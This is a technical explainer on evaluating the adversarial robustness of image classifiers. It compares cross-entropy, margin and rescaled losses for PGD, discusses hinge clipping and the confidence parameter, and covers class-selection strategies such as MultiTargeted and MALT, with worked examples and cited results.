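Gaps of this size occur in networks not designed to resist attack. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained a small CIFAR-10 network without penalizing large weights and attacked it with a single sign step of 8/255. The average gap between the top two logits was 7.20 on images where the attack succeeded and 18.73 on images where it failed. The larger gap is just past the point where the true class drops out of the gradient.

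The attack left 14.04% accuracy, while a transfer attack using gradients from a separately trained copy of the network left only 13.22%. An attack that uses the model's own gradients should be at least as strong as one that uses another model's, so this is a symptom of gradient masking. When Lee and Chandrakasan divided the logits by 10 before computing the loss, accuracy fell to 3.51%. Dividing by 50 or 100 helped less, leaving 4.40% and 4.51%. Larger divisors flatten the logits further, which probably weakens the attack by giving more weight to classes whose logits are far below the highest.

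Their most effective correction, at 3.08%, replaced the loss with log p_r, which aimed the attack at the runner-up. The gradient of log p_r is ∇z_r − Σ p_i ∇z_i. When p_y is close to 1, the sum is nearly ∇z_y, so the gradient is nearly the full-size margin gradient, ∇z_r − ∇z_y.

Repeated steps reduced the harm. PGD with the same budget left 0.24% accuracy before correction and 0% after dividing by 10. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also reduced it. With a budget of 4/255, aiming at the runner-up lowered the accuracy under a single step by 8.71 percentage points on the network trained without weight decay and by 4.48 on the one trained with it.

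The same saturation is a by-product of defensive distillation. The developer trains a teacher network with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax, then trains a second network, with the same division, to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on the training images. To give confident answers despite the division, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual. The developer removes the division at test time, so these logits enter the softmax at full size and saturate it.

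In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation at T = 100 raised the average sum of the absolute logits on MNIST from 5.8 to 482. They adapted an attack by Papernot and colleagues that changes as few pixels as possible and had succeeded on only 0.45% of images against distilled networks. Taking gradients through the softmax failed at first because the gradients vanished. Dividing the logits by T restored the gradients, and with two smaller changes the attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation had added no protection against it, although Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

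This attack confirms that large logits make the gradients through a softmax vanish and that dividing the logits restores them, but it used neither PGD nor cross-entropy and does not test the margin loss. It also shows that using logits is not enough by itself. The Papernot attack as first published took its gradients from the logits, but by Carlini and Wagner's account it still failed, because it added up the changes in all the competing logits. A rise from −40 to −20 in a class with no chance of being predicted could therefore outweigh a useful gain for the target. The margin loss compares only the two classes that determine the prediction.

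### The Atzmon et al. model

The clearest example for PGD itself is a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, trained with a method that controls the position of the decision boundary. It classifies 81.30% of unperturbed test images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it with perturbations of ℓ∞ norm at most 0.031, using six versions of PGD and APGD, each with 100 iterations and five restarts.

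| Loss | Robust accuracy, six versions of PGD | Robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 78.94% in every case | 78.94% |
| margin | 40.21% to 42.30% | about 40% |

The network appears almost immune to the attack with cross-entropy, but changing only the loss to the margin loss makes about half of its correct answers wrong. The seven identical results came from step sizes ranging from ε/10 to 2ε, and such different searches would hardly agree to a hundredth of a percentage point if they were following real gradients. Random starts may explain much of the small drop from 81.30%, because APGD on cross-entropy with one start left accuracy at 79.67%. The problem is milder in the same team's MNIST network, where APGD left accuracy at 98.79% with cross-entropy and about 93% with the margin loss.

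Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit size by running PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, with the CIFAR-10 network's logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing by these constants cannot change any prediction, so the network's true robustness stays the same. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

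Yu and Xu's measurements show why the divisor has to be so large. In most of the networks that attackers study, the top two logits are close together. The gap stays below 10 in an adversarially trained network called TRADES, for example, but it runs into the thousands in the Atzmon network and reaches about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still far too large for single precision, while dividing it by 1,000 leaves only 10.

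A fixed divisor suits only some networks and some images. Yu and Xu therefore rescale the logits afresh at every step. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), is

MIFPE = CE( T · z / Δ )

Here Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits, and T is set to about 1. The program treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on logits whose top two are always 1 apart. At that gap, with two classes, 1 − p_y is 0.27, which is nowhere near the rounding limits. (Normalised margin losses also divide by a gap between logits, but they let the gap contribute to the gradient.)

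Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size on the Atzmon network. Robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the margin loss and 40.06% with MIFPE, which rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy. Rescaling the logits therefore fixes cross-entropy completely on this network. MIFPE still averages over all the wrong classes, and a high value still does not guarantee an error, so neither property can have caused the 39-point gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss. The gap came from the saturated softmax, which the margin loss avoids because it has no softmax.

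### Whether rounding explains the smaller differences

The Atzmon network is an extreme case, but Yu and Xu also found differences on TRADES, where no gap is large enough to saturate single precision. The figures were 55.21% with cross-entropy, 53.94% with the margin loss and 53.22% with MIFPE. They attribute these differences to floating-point error too, specifically small rounding errors that grow as an image nears the decision boundary.

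Their main evidence comes from varying T. In a two-class calculation in half precision, the relative error of the gradient was smallest near T = 1 and grew as T moved away from 1 in either direction. The strength of attacks on TRADES followed a similar curve, peaking near the same value. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the true class's lead shrank quickly to almost nothing under cross-entropy and then stayed positive, while under MIFPE it fell smoothly below zero.

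But T also controls the weights of the competitors, which could produce the same pattern even in exact arithmetic. When T is near zero, the weights are almost equal, so the attack uses its budget on classes that cannot overtake the true class. The stalled images can also be explained without rounding, since cross-entropy can be highest at a point where several classes nearly tie and the true class is still ahead. MIFPE would escape such points because it divides by Δ. As an image approaches the boundary, Δ shrinks, the rescaled logits grow, and the weights concentrate on the runner-up. The loss therefore changes from a broad average over competitors to the margin loss just as M is about to change sign.

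One of Yu and Xu's experiments favours this second explanation. They repeated the attack on TRADES in half, single and double precision, which keep 11, 24 and 53 significant binary digits. If rounding were weakening the cross-entropy attack, double precision should have corrected most of the problem, but the robust accuracy under plain PGD hardly changed. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. The result also suggests that rounding was not the main problem on this network.

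Another of their experiments tested whether including more classes helps. They scaled up the logits until the probabilities of the lowest-scoring classes underflowed to zero, which removed those classes from the gradient. The attack on TRADES was stronger when more classes remained, and they infer that the margin loss is weaker because it ignores most of the logits. But removing more classes required a larger multiplier, which also sharpened the weights and widened the gap between the top two logits, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

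A later paper puts the rounding argument on a mathematical footing. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rewrite the cross-entropy gradient of a correctly classified image as a chain of gaps between neighbouring classes, in order of their logits:

∇CE = (1 − p_y) ∇M + (1 − p_y − p_r) (∇z_3 − ∇z_r) + …

In this formula, z_3 is the third-largest logit. For the cat picture, the gradient is 0.295 ∇M + 0.035 (∇z_truck − ∇z_dog). The first term of the chain is the margin gradient, and it has the largest coefficient. Yu and colleagues bound the rounding error in this term by a constant that depends on the number format, and choose T to make the term as large as possible relative to that constant. The best T, called t*, depends on all the logits, so in their loss, T-MIFPE, they recompute it before every step.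 They use a different rule once an image is misclassified.

The assumption of a constant error is questionable because floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. Multiplying a gradient by a small constant therefore barely changes its relative error until the result approaches the smallest number the format can hold. The bound fits the subtraction p_y − 1 near saturation better than it fits small values of T.

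Even if the bound is correct, moving from T = 1 to t* gains little. With two classes, t* is about 1.28, and the first term is only about 3.5% larger there. The results are consistent with this. On TRADES, T-MIFPE and MIFPE both left 53.27% accuracy. On the Atzmon network, T-MIFPE left 40.12% and MIFPE 40.15%, while the plain margin loss was slightly better than either at 40.07%. On two ImageNet networks, T-MIFPE was slightly worse than MIFPE. The cross-entropy and margin figures in the 2025 paper match those of 2023 to the hundredth, although the 2025 paper describes a different step-size schedule, so differences of a few hundredths between the losses may reflect the schedule.

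## Hinge clipping and the confidence parameter

Many implementations cap the margin loss. Once M exceeds a chosen value κ, called the confidence parameter, the loss stops rising and its gradient becomes zero. The cap comes from the original Carlini-Wagner attack, where it helps keep the perturbation small. PGD already limits the perturbation by projection, so κ has almost no effect on the robust accuracy measured on an ordinary classifier. κ matters when the perturbed image must still cause an error after rounding, on a model with random components, or on a different network.

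### From the targeted hinge to min(M, κ)

Carlini and Wagner added κ to the best of their seven objectives. To reach a chosen class t, their attack minimises

f = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The first argument is the lead of the strongest other class over t. It falls as the attack progresses, and f stops falling when t is ahead by κ. Minimising f is the same as maximising −f, and −max(a, b) equals min(−a, −b), so the attack maximises

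min( z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, κ )

An attacker who needs only an error can replace the targeted margin with M, which gives the form for PGD:

maximise min(M, κ)

The gradient of min(M, κ) is ∇M when M is below κ and zero when M is above it. Plotted against M, the loss is a sloping line that turns flat at κ, hence the name "hinge". Code often uses −max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i + κ, 0) instead, which equals min(M, κ) − κ and has the same gradient because κ is constant.

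With κ = 0, the gradient vanishes as soon as the classifier makes an error. With κ = 5, it vanishes only when the highest-scoring wrong class leads the true class by 5 logits, which makes the wrong class about 148 times as probable.

### One image under three settings

Suppose the cat picture, with M = −1, is a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, takes sign steps of 2/255 and starts from the original image. Assume M is linear within the budget and rises by 2.5 with each full step. After four steps every pixel is at the edge of the allowed region, and the projection cancels any further move.

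| Steps taken | M with κ = 0 | M with κ = 5 | M without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 9 |

All three attacks succeed at the first step. With κ = 0, the gradient is then zero, so its sign is zero and the image stops changing. With κ = 5, the attack continues until a step raises M from 4 to 6.5, past the cap. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, so when the gradient is zero, it divides zero by zero and fills the image with invalid values unless the code adds a small constant to the denominator.

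Momentum can keep the image moving after the gradient has vanished. If an attack carries a quarter of each move into the next, the image moves another third of a step in total, and M ends near 2.3 with κ = 0. Some attacks instead keep a decaying sum of past gradients and step along its sign. Once the gradient is zero, this sum shrinks but its signs don't change, so the attack keeps taking full-size steps in the old direction. In this linear example it would reach M = 9 despite the cap. On a real network the old direction may no longer be a good one, and the image could even cross back to the correct side, where the gradient is nonzero again.

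An attack that keeps the point with the highest loss cannot rank points with M above κ, since they all have a loss of κ. With κ = 0, it may therefore keep a point at M = 0.01 even if it later reaches one at M = 2. Both points count as errors, so the choice doesn't affect robust accuracy.

For any κ ≥ 0, the capped and uncapped attacks have the same loss and gradient until the first misclassification. If they start from the same point and use the same step rule, they follow the same path and reach that misclassification at the same step. This also holds for APGD, because its step-size decisions up to then depend only on loss values that are identical in both attacks. An attacker who checks every point along the path for misclassification therefore gets the same robust accuracy with κ = 0, κ = 50 or no cap.

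The cap can change the result if the attacker checks only the last point. An uncapped attack may cross the decision boundary, continue through a curved region and end at a point the model classifies correctly. With κ = 0 and no momentum, the capped attack stays at the first misclassified point, so the cap works like early stopping.

Mądry and colleagues tested both versions on their MNIST network, with 40 steps and one start. Accuracy was 94.0% with the margin loss and 93.9% with κ = 50. They don't give κ for the first figure, but they say they used Carlini and Wagner's suggested loss, which presumably means κ = 0. The difference is about ten images in a test set of 10,000, and the random starts could account for it. Cross-entropy was a slightly stronger attack than either, reducing accuracy to 93.2%.

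### Why the original attack needed a cap

The original attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus c times the hinge. If an attack moves an image a distance d in one direction and M = 2d − 1, the classifier errs once d exceeds 0.5. Without a cap on the margin, the attack minimises d² − c(2d − 1), which gives d = c. The perturbation is then twice as large as necessary at c = 1 and twenty times as large at c = 10, because the attack keeps increasing the distance to raise the margin after the classifier has already erred.

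With a cap at κ = 0, the objective becomes d² + c · max(1 − 2d, 0). Past the boundary only d² remains, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. In this simple example, the best distance is exactly 0.5 for every c of 0.5 or more. Without the cap, a search over c would find this distance only at c = 0.5.

Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* that, in their version of the attack, the hinge term stays fixed once an example succeeds, so the trade-off constant no longer affects how far the example ends up from the original.

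PGD has no distance term, so the attacker gains nothing from a smaller perturbation. The cap can save computation if the program removes finished images from the batch, but a simple check for misclassification does that too.

### Rounding and random models

An image file usually stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, but the attack treats pixel values as continuous. Saving the result moves each value by up to half a level, or 1/510. In the example above, a step of 2/255 raises M by 2.5, so rounding could lower M by at most 0.625, and only if every rounding error lowered it. If the errors are random and all 3,072 pixel values matter about equally, the errors mostly cancel and typically change M by about 0.007. A κ of 1 would be more than enough here, even in the worst case.

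Many ℓ∞ attacks avoid this small problem. If the original image has 256 levels and both the step size and the budget are whole numbers of levels, an attack that starts from the original image keeps every pixel on one of those levels. A random start moves pixels off these levels, but any pixel that ends at the edge of the budget is back on a valid level.

Rounding matters more for the original attack, which makes very small changes and, with κ = 0, stops at the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, if rounding has weakened the attack, change one pixel value at a time until they restore its strength. This repair never failed in their experiments, and they report success rates only for rounded images. They say rounding rarely affects success when the perturbation is much larger, such as one from a sign attack with a budget of 0.1.

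Random components in a model create a similar problem. Suppose M varies between forward passes, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. An image with a mean margin of 0 then causes an error on 50% of passes, one with a mean of 1 on 84%, and one with a mean of 2 on 98%. With κ = 0, the gradient is zero on every pass that gives an error, so the attack moves on half of the passes when the mean is 0 but on only 2% when it is 2. With a larger κ, the attack keeps moving until the margin is large enough to cause errors reliably.

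Hartl and colleagues chose such a margin for an attack on network traffic. Their classifier reads a connection packet by packet and flags it as harmful if a single logit is positive. The attacker disguises harmful traffic by lengthening packets and delaying them, but the network between attacker and victim adds noise to the delays. Hartl and colleagues therefore moved the cap from a logit of 0 to −0.2, where the classifier gives a 55% probability that the traffic is harmless. The κ in their formula is the trade-off constant, called c above. They went past the boundary for the same reason as with a random model, although the noise here is in the input.

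### Transfer to another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the source, and uses it against another, the target. The two networks have different decision boundaries, so the target may still correctly classify an image that is just past the source's boundary.

Carlini and Wagner tested how the confidence parameter κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. As they raised κ from 0 to 20 in attacks on one network, the share of examples that also fooled the other rose linearly, then levelled off near 100%. When the target was a defensively distilled network, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. The larger logits of distilled networks cannot directly explain this higher κ, because κ applies to the margin on the source network, which was not distilled.

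These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that reaches the required margin, so a higher κ also means a larger perturbation. In the one-dimensional example, the distance is (1 + κ)/2, which is 0.5 at κ = 0 and 3 at κ = 5. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of distance. Under PGD, the budget is the same for every κ, so any gain in transfer must come from how the attack uses that budget.

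Mądry and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind on MNIST. They perturbed images using a separately trained copy of their network and tested the original on them. Accuracy was 97.0% with the margin loss, 96.4% with κ = 50 and 96.0% with 40 steps on cross-entropy. Raising κ to 50 therefore lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 when they attacked the network directly. On images made with a different architecture, accuracy was 95.7% with κ = 50 and 96.4% with cross-entropy.

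The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the model left 78.7% accuracy with the margin loss and 64.2% with cross-entropy, while direct attacks left 46.8% and 45.8%. Clipping would produce this pattern if it stopped the attack at the copy's decision boundary. This is only a likely explanation, because Mądry and colleagues did not report a run with κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, and the transfer attacks used 30 steps for the margin loss and 7 for cross-entropy.

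Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that cross-entropy also limits how far an attack can raise the target's logit. In a targeted attack, this loss is −log p_t, where t is the chosen class. Its gradient approaches zero as p_t approaches 1, whereas the gradient of a logit does not. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network, attacks using cross-entropy could not raise the target's logit past a certain level in 250 iterations, but attacks using the logit losses, including a margin loss with κ = 20, could.

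Cross-entropy nevertheless caused the first error sooner. When Ozbulak and colleagues gave every step the same total size, cross-entropy took 55 iterations on average to change the prediction to the target, and the margin loss took 95. Cross-entropy took 116 when they used the sign of its gradient, as ℓ∞ PGD does. They did not test the sign of the margin gradient, so the experiment does not show which loss is faster in ℓ∞ PGD. They also suggest that examples made with cross-entropy transfer less well, but their experiments measured how easily networks could detect the examples and did not test transfer.

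The limit applies only to targeted cross-entropy. Untargeted PGD maximises −log p_y, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y. This factor approaches 1 as the classifier becomes confident in a wrong answer, and with two classes and M = 9 it is 0.9999. PGD with its usual loss therefore keeps raising the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer after the first error, which is consistent with its good transfer results on CIFAR-10.

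*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) connects the limit to transfer in targeted attacks. The paper tracks the logits of 50 adversarial images during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes rose quickly and then levelled off. In a two-class calculation, the target's probability p_t is already 0.998 at a lead of 6. With a simpler loss, −z_t, the lead kept growing, and the images fooled a second network, VGG-16, far more often. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before computing cross-entropy also let the lead keep growing.

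Weng and colleagues attribute the plateau to vanishing gradients, but a small gradient should not stop an attack that uses only its sign. Momentum could be part of the explanation. Weng and colleagues note that most targeted transfer attacks use it, and if an attack adds up raw gradients, the large early ones outweigh the small later ones. Dividing the logits would help with this, but it also gives more weight to the weaker competitors, and −z_t, unlike the margin loss, ignores the competitors. The results support aiming for a large lead in targeted transfer attacks, but they do not test the hinge, which at a low κ would impose the same plateau that Weng and colleagues try to remove.

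### Two implementation errors

It is easy to clip the wrong side of the margin when adapting Carlini and Wagner's hinge to PGD. Their targeted attack with κ = 0 minimises max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0). Replacing t with y gives max(M, 0), where M = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, and a programmer may then maximise this because PGD maximises its loss. But M is negative on every correctly classified image, so the loss and its gradient are both 0 there. The attack never leaves its starting point, and the model appears almost perfectly robust. The correct loss is min(M, 0), which increases with M while M is negative.

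| Cat picture | M | Correct: min(M, 0) | Wrong: max(M, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the attack | −1 | −1, gradient ∇M | 0, gradient zero |
| after an error | 1.5 | 0, gradient zero | 1.5, gradient ∇M |

A positive κ can hide a hinge on the wrong side. If the programmer maximises max(M, −κ) with κ = 5, the gradient is zero only on images that the classifier gets right by more than 5 logits. The attack works normally on the others, so the reported robust accuracy looks plausible but is too high. With κ = 50, the error may have no effect on a network with small logits. A direct test is to compute the loss on correctly classified images before the attack. The loss should differ from image to image, and identical values mean that the hinge is on the wrong side.

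The other error is to put κ outside the hinge. In min(M, 0) + κ, the parameter only adds a constant, so the gradient still vanishes at M = 0. M + κ has no hinge, so the margin is uncapped for any κ. Neither version changes robust accuracy if the attacker checks every point, but a paper that used either would report a confidence setting that had no effect. In a transfer experiment, min(M, 0) + κ could make a margin attack look weak because it stops at the boundary. Running the attack with two values of κ, both low enough for it to reach, exposes the error, because the final margins should differ if κ is implemented correctly.

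### Choosing κ

Published values of the confidence parameter κ range from 0 to 50. Carlini and Wagner used 0 for their main attacks, and MindSpore's library version of the attack (*Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*) also defaults to 0. Both versions search for the smallest perturbation, so 0 is a natural choice. Mądry and colleagues used κ = 50 with PGD.

A κ above the largest M that the attack can reach has no effect. In the cat example, M never exceeds 9, so κ = 10 and κ = 50 give identical attacks. κ = 50 probably has no effect on most adversarially trained networks either, because their top two logits tend to be close together. On a network whose logits differ by thousands, κ = 50 could stop the attack soon after the first error. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would require multiplying κ by 100 to keep the same stopping point, so κ is hard to interpret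 without knowing the typical size of the logits.

Papers do not always state κ. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes its margin attack as the ℓ∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, optimised with 30 steps of PGD, but does not give κ in the main text. The omission matters little for robust accuracy on a deterministic model if the attack checks for misclassification at every step. For transfer or for a randomised model, the attacker can leave out the hinge and record the first misclassified point separately, which removes the need to choose κ.

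## Which competing class the attack pursues

The gradient of M includes only one wrong class, the current runner-up, so it changes abruptly when another wrong class becomes the runner-up. An attack on M is greedy because each step pushes toward the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, even if that class cannot overtake the true class within the budget.

### A runner-up that cannot win

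The cat picture from earlier has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. Suppose the attacker can change the picture in only one direction, by an amount u between −1 and 1. The cat logit stays at 2, the dog logit becomes 1 + 0.5u and the truck logit becomes −1 − 4u.

| u | Dog | Truck | Runner-up | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 3 | truck | 1 (error) |
| −0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 | tie | −1.22 |
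| 0 (original) | 1 | −1 | dog | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −5 | dog | −0.5 |

At the original picture, the runner-up is dog, and increasing u raises its logit. The attack therefore moves to u = 1 and stops there, where dog's logit is still 0.5 below cat's. The errors are all at the other end of the range, where truck's logit exceeds cat's. Gradient ascent from the original picture does not reach them, because M would first have to fall from −1 to −1.22. A random start helps only if it lands below u = −0.44, where truck is already the runner-up, which happens 28% of the time.

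Cross-entropy succeeds when it starts from the original picture because its gradient includes both competing classes. At that point, dog has a weight of 0.881 and truck 0.119, so their combined slope along u is 0.881 × 0.5 − 0.119 × 4, or −0.036. The first step and the later ones therefore go left, towards the error. With random starts, cross-entropy succeeds 51% of the time.

This works only if the class that can win is not too far behind, because a class's weight shrinks exponentially as its logit falls. Suppose truck's logit started at −2 and rose by 5 on the way to u = −1. It would still finish at 3 and beat cat, but its weight at the original picture would be only 0.047, too little to outweigh dog. The cross-entropy attack would then move right and fail as well.

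Spreading the gradient over all classes also has a drawback, which grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has 998 wrong classes besides the runner-up. If they all have the same logit, the runner-up's logit must exceed theirs by log 998, or 6.9, for the runner-up to receive half of the gradient's weight on wrong classes. With ten classes, a lead of 2.1 is enough. When the lead is smaller, most of that weight goes to the other wrong classes, many of which may have no chance of becoming the predicted class.

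Gowal and colleagues measured how often the greedy choice fails on random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. Over a million trials, PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes could win and 92.39% when only one could. They also found that the attack became less reliable as fewer classes could win, and with a good classifier, usually only a few can.

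### MultiTargeted: one run for each class

Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted as a remedy, which removes the maximum from the loss. For each wrong class t, the attacker starts from a random point and runs PGD on the margin z_t − z_y, keeping t fixed. In the example above, the run for truck maximises −3 − 4u and reaches u = −1 from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues prove that this always finds the best perturbation under three conditions:

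- The logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed region.
- The region is convex, as it is for the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.
- The attacker makes at least one run for each of the K − 1 wrong classes.

Each looser margin is then linear, and every local maximum of a linear function on a convex region is also a global maximum. Given enough steps, PGD therefore reaches the maximum of each looser margin, and the largest of these maxima is the maximum of M. A single run on M is not guaranteed to reach it, because M is a maximum of linear functions and can have several separate peaks. A single run on cross-entropy is not guaranteed to reach it either.

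Deep networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases with a non-convex region in which ordinary PGD on M is more likely to succeed than MultiTargeted. With a fixed amount of computation, MultiTargeted also has fewer random starts for each loss. On CIFAR-10, each of the nine wrong classes gets a ninth of the runs.

The main comparison between ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted gives each attack 180,000 gradient evaluations per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. Ordinary PGD uses an optimiser, step size and loss tuned for each model, while MultiTargeted uses one fixed setting. The combined attack alternates between M and the looser margins and takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted. The figures are robust accuracies.

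| Model | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 88.36% and 44.03% results to MultiTargeted, but the combined attack produced them. The distinction hardly matters on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was the strongest of the three attacks, so fixing the class gave no advantage.

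Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the networks are to linear. They collected the gradients of every logit at a hundred random points around each test image and checked how far these gradients shared a few common directions, as they would in a nearly linear network. The CIFAR-10 networks came close to this pattern, but the MNIST network did not. A smaller MNIST network was more linear, and MultiTargeted worked better on it.

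The choice of class can also affect whether one model looks more robust than another. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues compared a standard adversarially trained network with one that had extra blocks for removing noise. The network with the extra blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### Choosing a few classes to attack

One full pass of MultiTargeted takes nine runs on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the attack to the T wrong classes with the largest logits. On three of their four CIFAR-10 models, targeting two classes was enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

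In the minimum-margin attack, from *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, the attacker ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the unperturbed image and keeps the top three. The attacker then maximises z_t − z_y for each class t in turn, using APGD's step-size rule, and stops as soon as one run succeeds. On CIFAR-10, targeting three classes gave 99.13% of the success rate of targeting all nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, it gave 99.49% of the success rate of targeting all 99. Together, the ranking and the early stop saved 76% of the computing time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100.

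The same paper compares the losses in 20-step PGD attacks. These figures are success rates, so higher means stronger.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
| M | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| z_t − z_y, separate runs | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

Separate runs beat M by about two percentage points on every dataset. But they give the attacker several attempts per image, and the other two losses apparently had only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Gowal and colleagues equalised the computation and found a smaller gain of about half a point on CIFAR-10.

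Ranking classes by their logits has the same weakness as M. It considers how far behind a class is and ignores how fast the class can catch up. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, divide one by the other. For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance at which class t draws level with the true class is

(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖₂

In the cat example, dog is 1 behind and gains 0.5 per unit of u, so it would need a distance of 2. Truck is 3 behind but gains 4 per unit, so it needs only 0.75. The budget is 1, so truck is the right target even though its logit is much lower. (For an ℓ∞ budget, the matching divisor is the sum of the absolute gradient entries.)

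The MALT attack computes this score for the 100 wrong classes with the largest logits and targets the nine with the best scores. Computing the scores takes only 100 backward passes, while nine runs of 100 steps take a total of 1,800 forward and backward passes. On some ImageNet images, AutoAttack failed but MALT succeeded by targeting a class with a much lower logit rank, 18th in one case and 52nd in another.

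MALT uses the targeted DLR loss, a rescaled margin, so its results do not measure the performance of the plain looser margin. AutoAttack uses the same loss against nine classes but picks them by logit, so comparing the two attacks shows the value of a better ranking. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some others, with about a fifth of the computation.

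### When the leading class keeps changing

An attack on M can also switch back and forth between two classes. Suppose the attacker brightens one pixel of the cat picture by u levels in steps of 2. The cat logit stays at 2, and the dog logit is 1 + 4u − 2.5u², which rises and then falls. The truck logit is the mirror image of the dog logit around u = 1.

| Step | u | Dog | Truck | Runner-up | M | Next move |
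|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dog | −1 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | truck | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dog | −1 | +2 |

The attack alternates between the two points forever. Between them, at u = 1, both competing classes have a logit of 2.5 and the classifier is wrong. A step of 1 would find this error immediately, so the attack alternates because its steps are too long. APGD would correct this by halving the step.

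The attack can alternate between classes in this way only if the logits are nonlinear in the input or the projection interferes. In a linear classifier, a class that trails the runner-up can overtake it during a step only if its margin has a larger gradient, measured for a sign step by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each switch therefore leads to a class whose margin can change faster, and the attack cannot return to the earlier class until some pixels reach the edge of the budget.

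A successful attack can also switch runner-up classes often. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues compared APGD with an attack that adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient, in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). Both attacks maximised M with the same step-size rule. The new attack changed its runner-up more often, and it had a higher success rate on 63 of 64 robust models. On most CIFAR-100 models the gain was between 0.2 and 1 percentage point. The new attack also moved further through the allowed region, so its frequent switching may be a by-product of a wider search rather than the reason it succeeded.

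Switching is more damaging in a targeted attack. The attacker must push down every class above the target, but the gradient of the strict targeted margin, z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, includes only the highest of them. Suppose the target is truck, with a constant logit of 0, while cat has a logit of 3 and dog has 2.5. One step that brightens pixel A lowers cat by 3 and raises dog by 1. One step that brightens pixel B lowers dog by 3 and raises cat by 1. Darkening either pixel has the opposite effect.

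When cat leads, a sign step brightens A and darkens B, which puts cat at −1 and dog at 6.5. Dog now leads, so the next step darkens A and brightens B, returning both logits to their starting values. Shorter steps do not help, because every such step leaves the sum of the two logits at 5.5, which keeps at least one of them above truck. But two steps that brighten both pixels would put cat at −1 and dog at −1.5, and truck would have the highest logit.

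*Constrained Gradient Descent* (2022) reports this pattern in real attacks. Lin, Lucas and colleagues ran APGD on the strict margin against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and counted how often the prediction changed to the same class. For 226 of 512 images, this happened at least ten times in one run at some budget. On another model, the number was 265.

Their Minimal Difference loss includes every class that is still ahead of the target. The attacker minimises

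Σ_i max(z_i + δ − z_t, 0)

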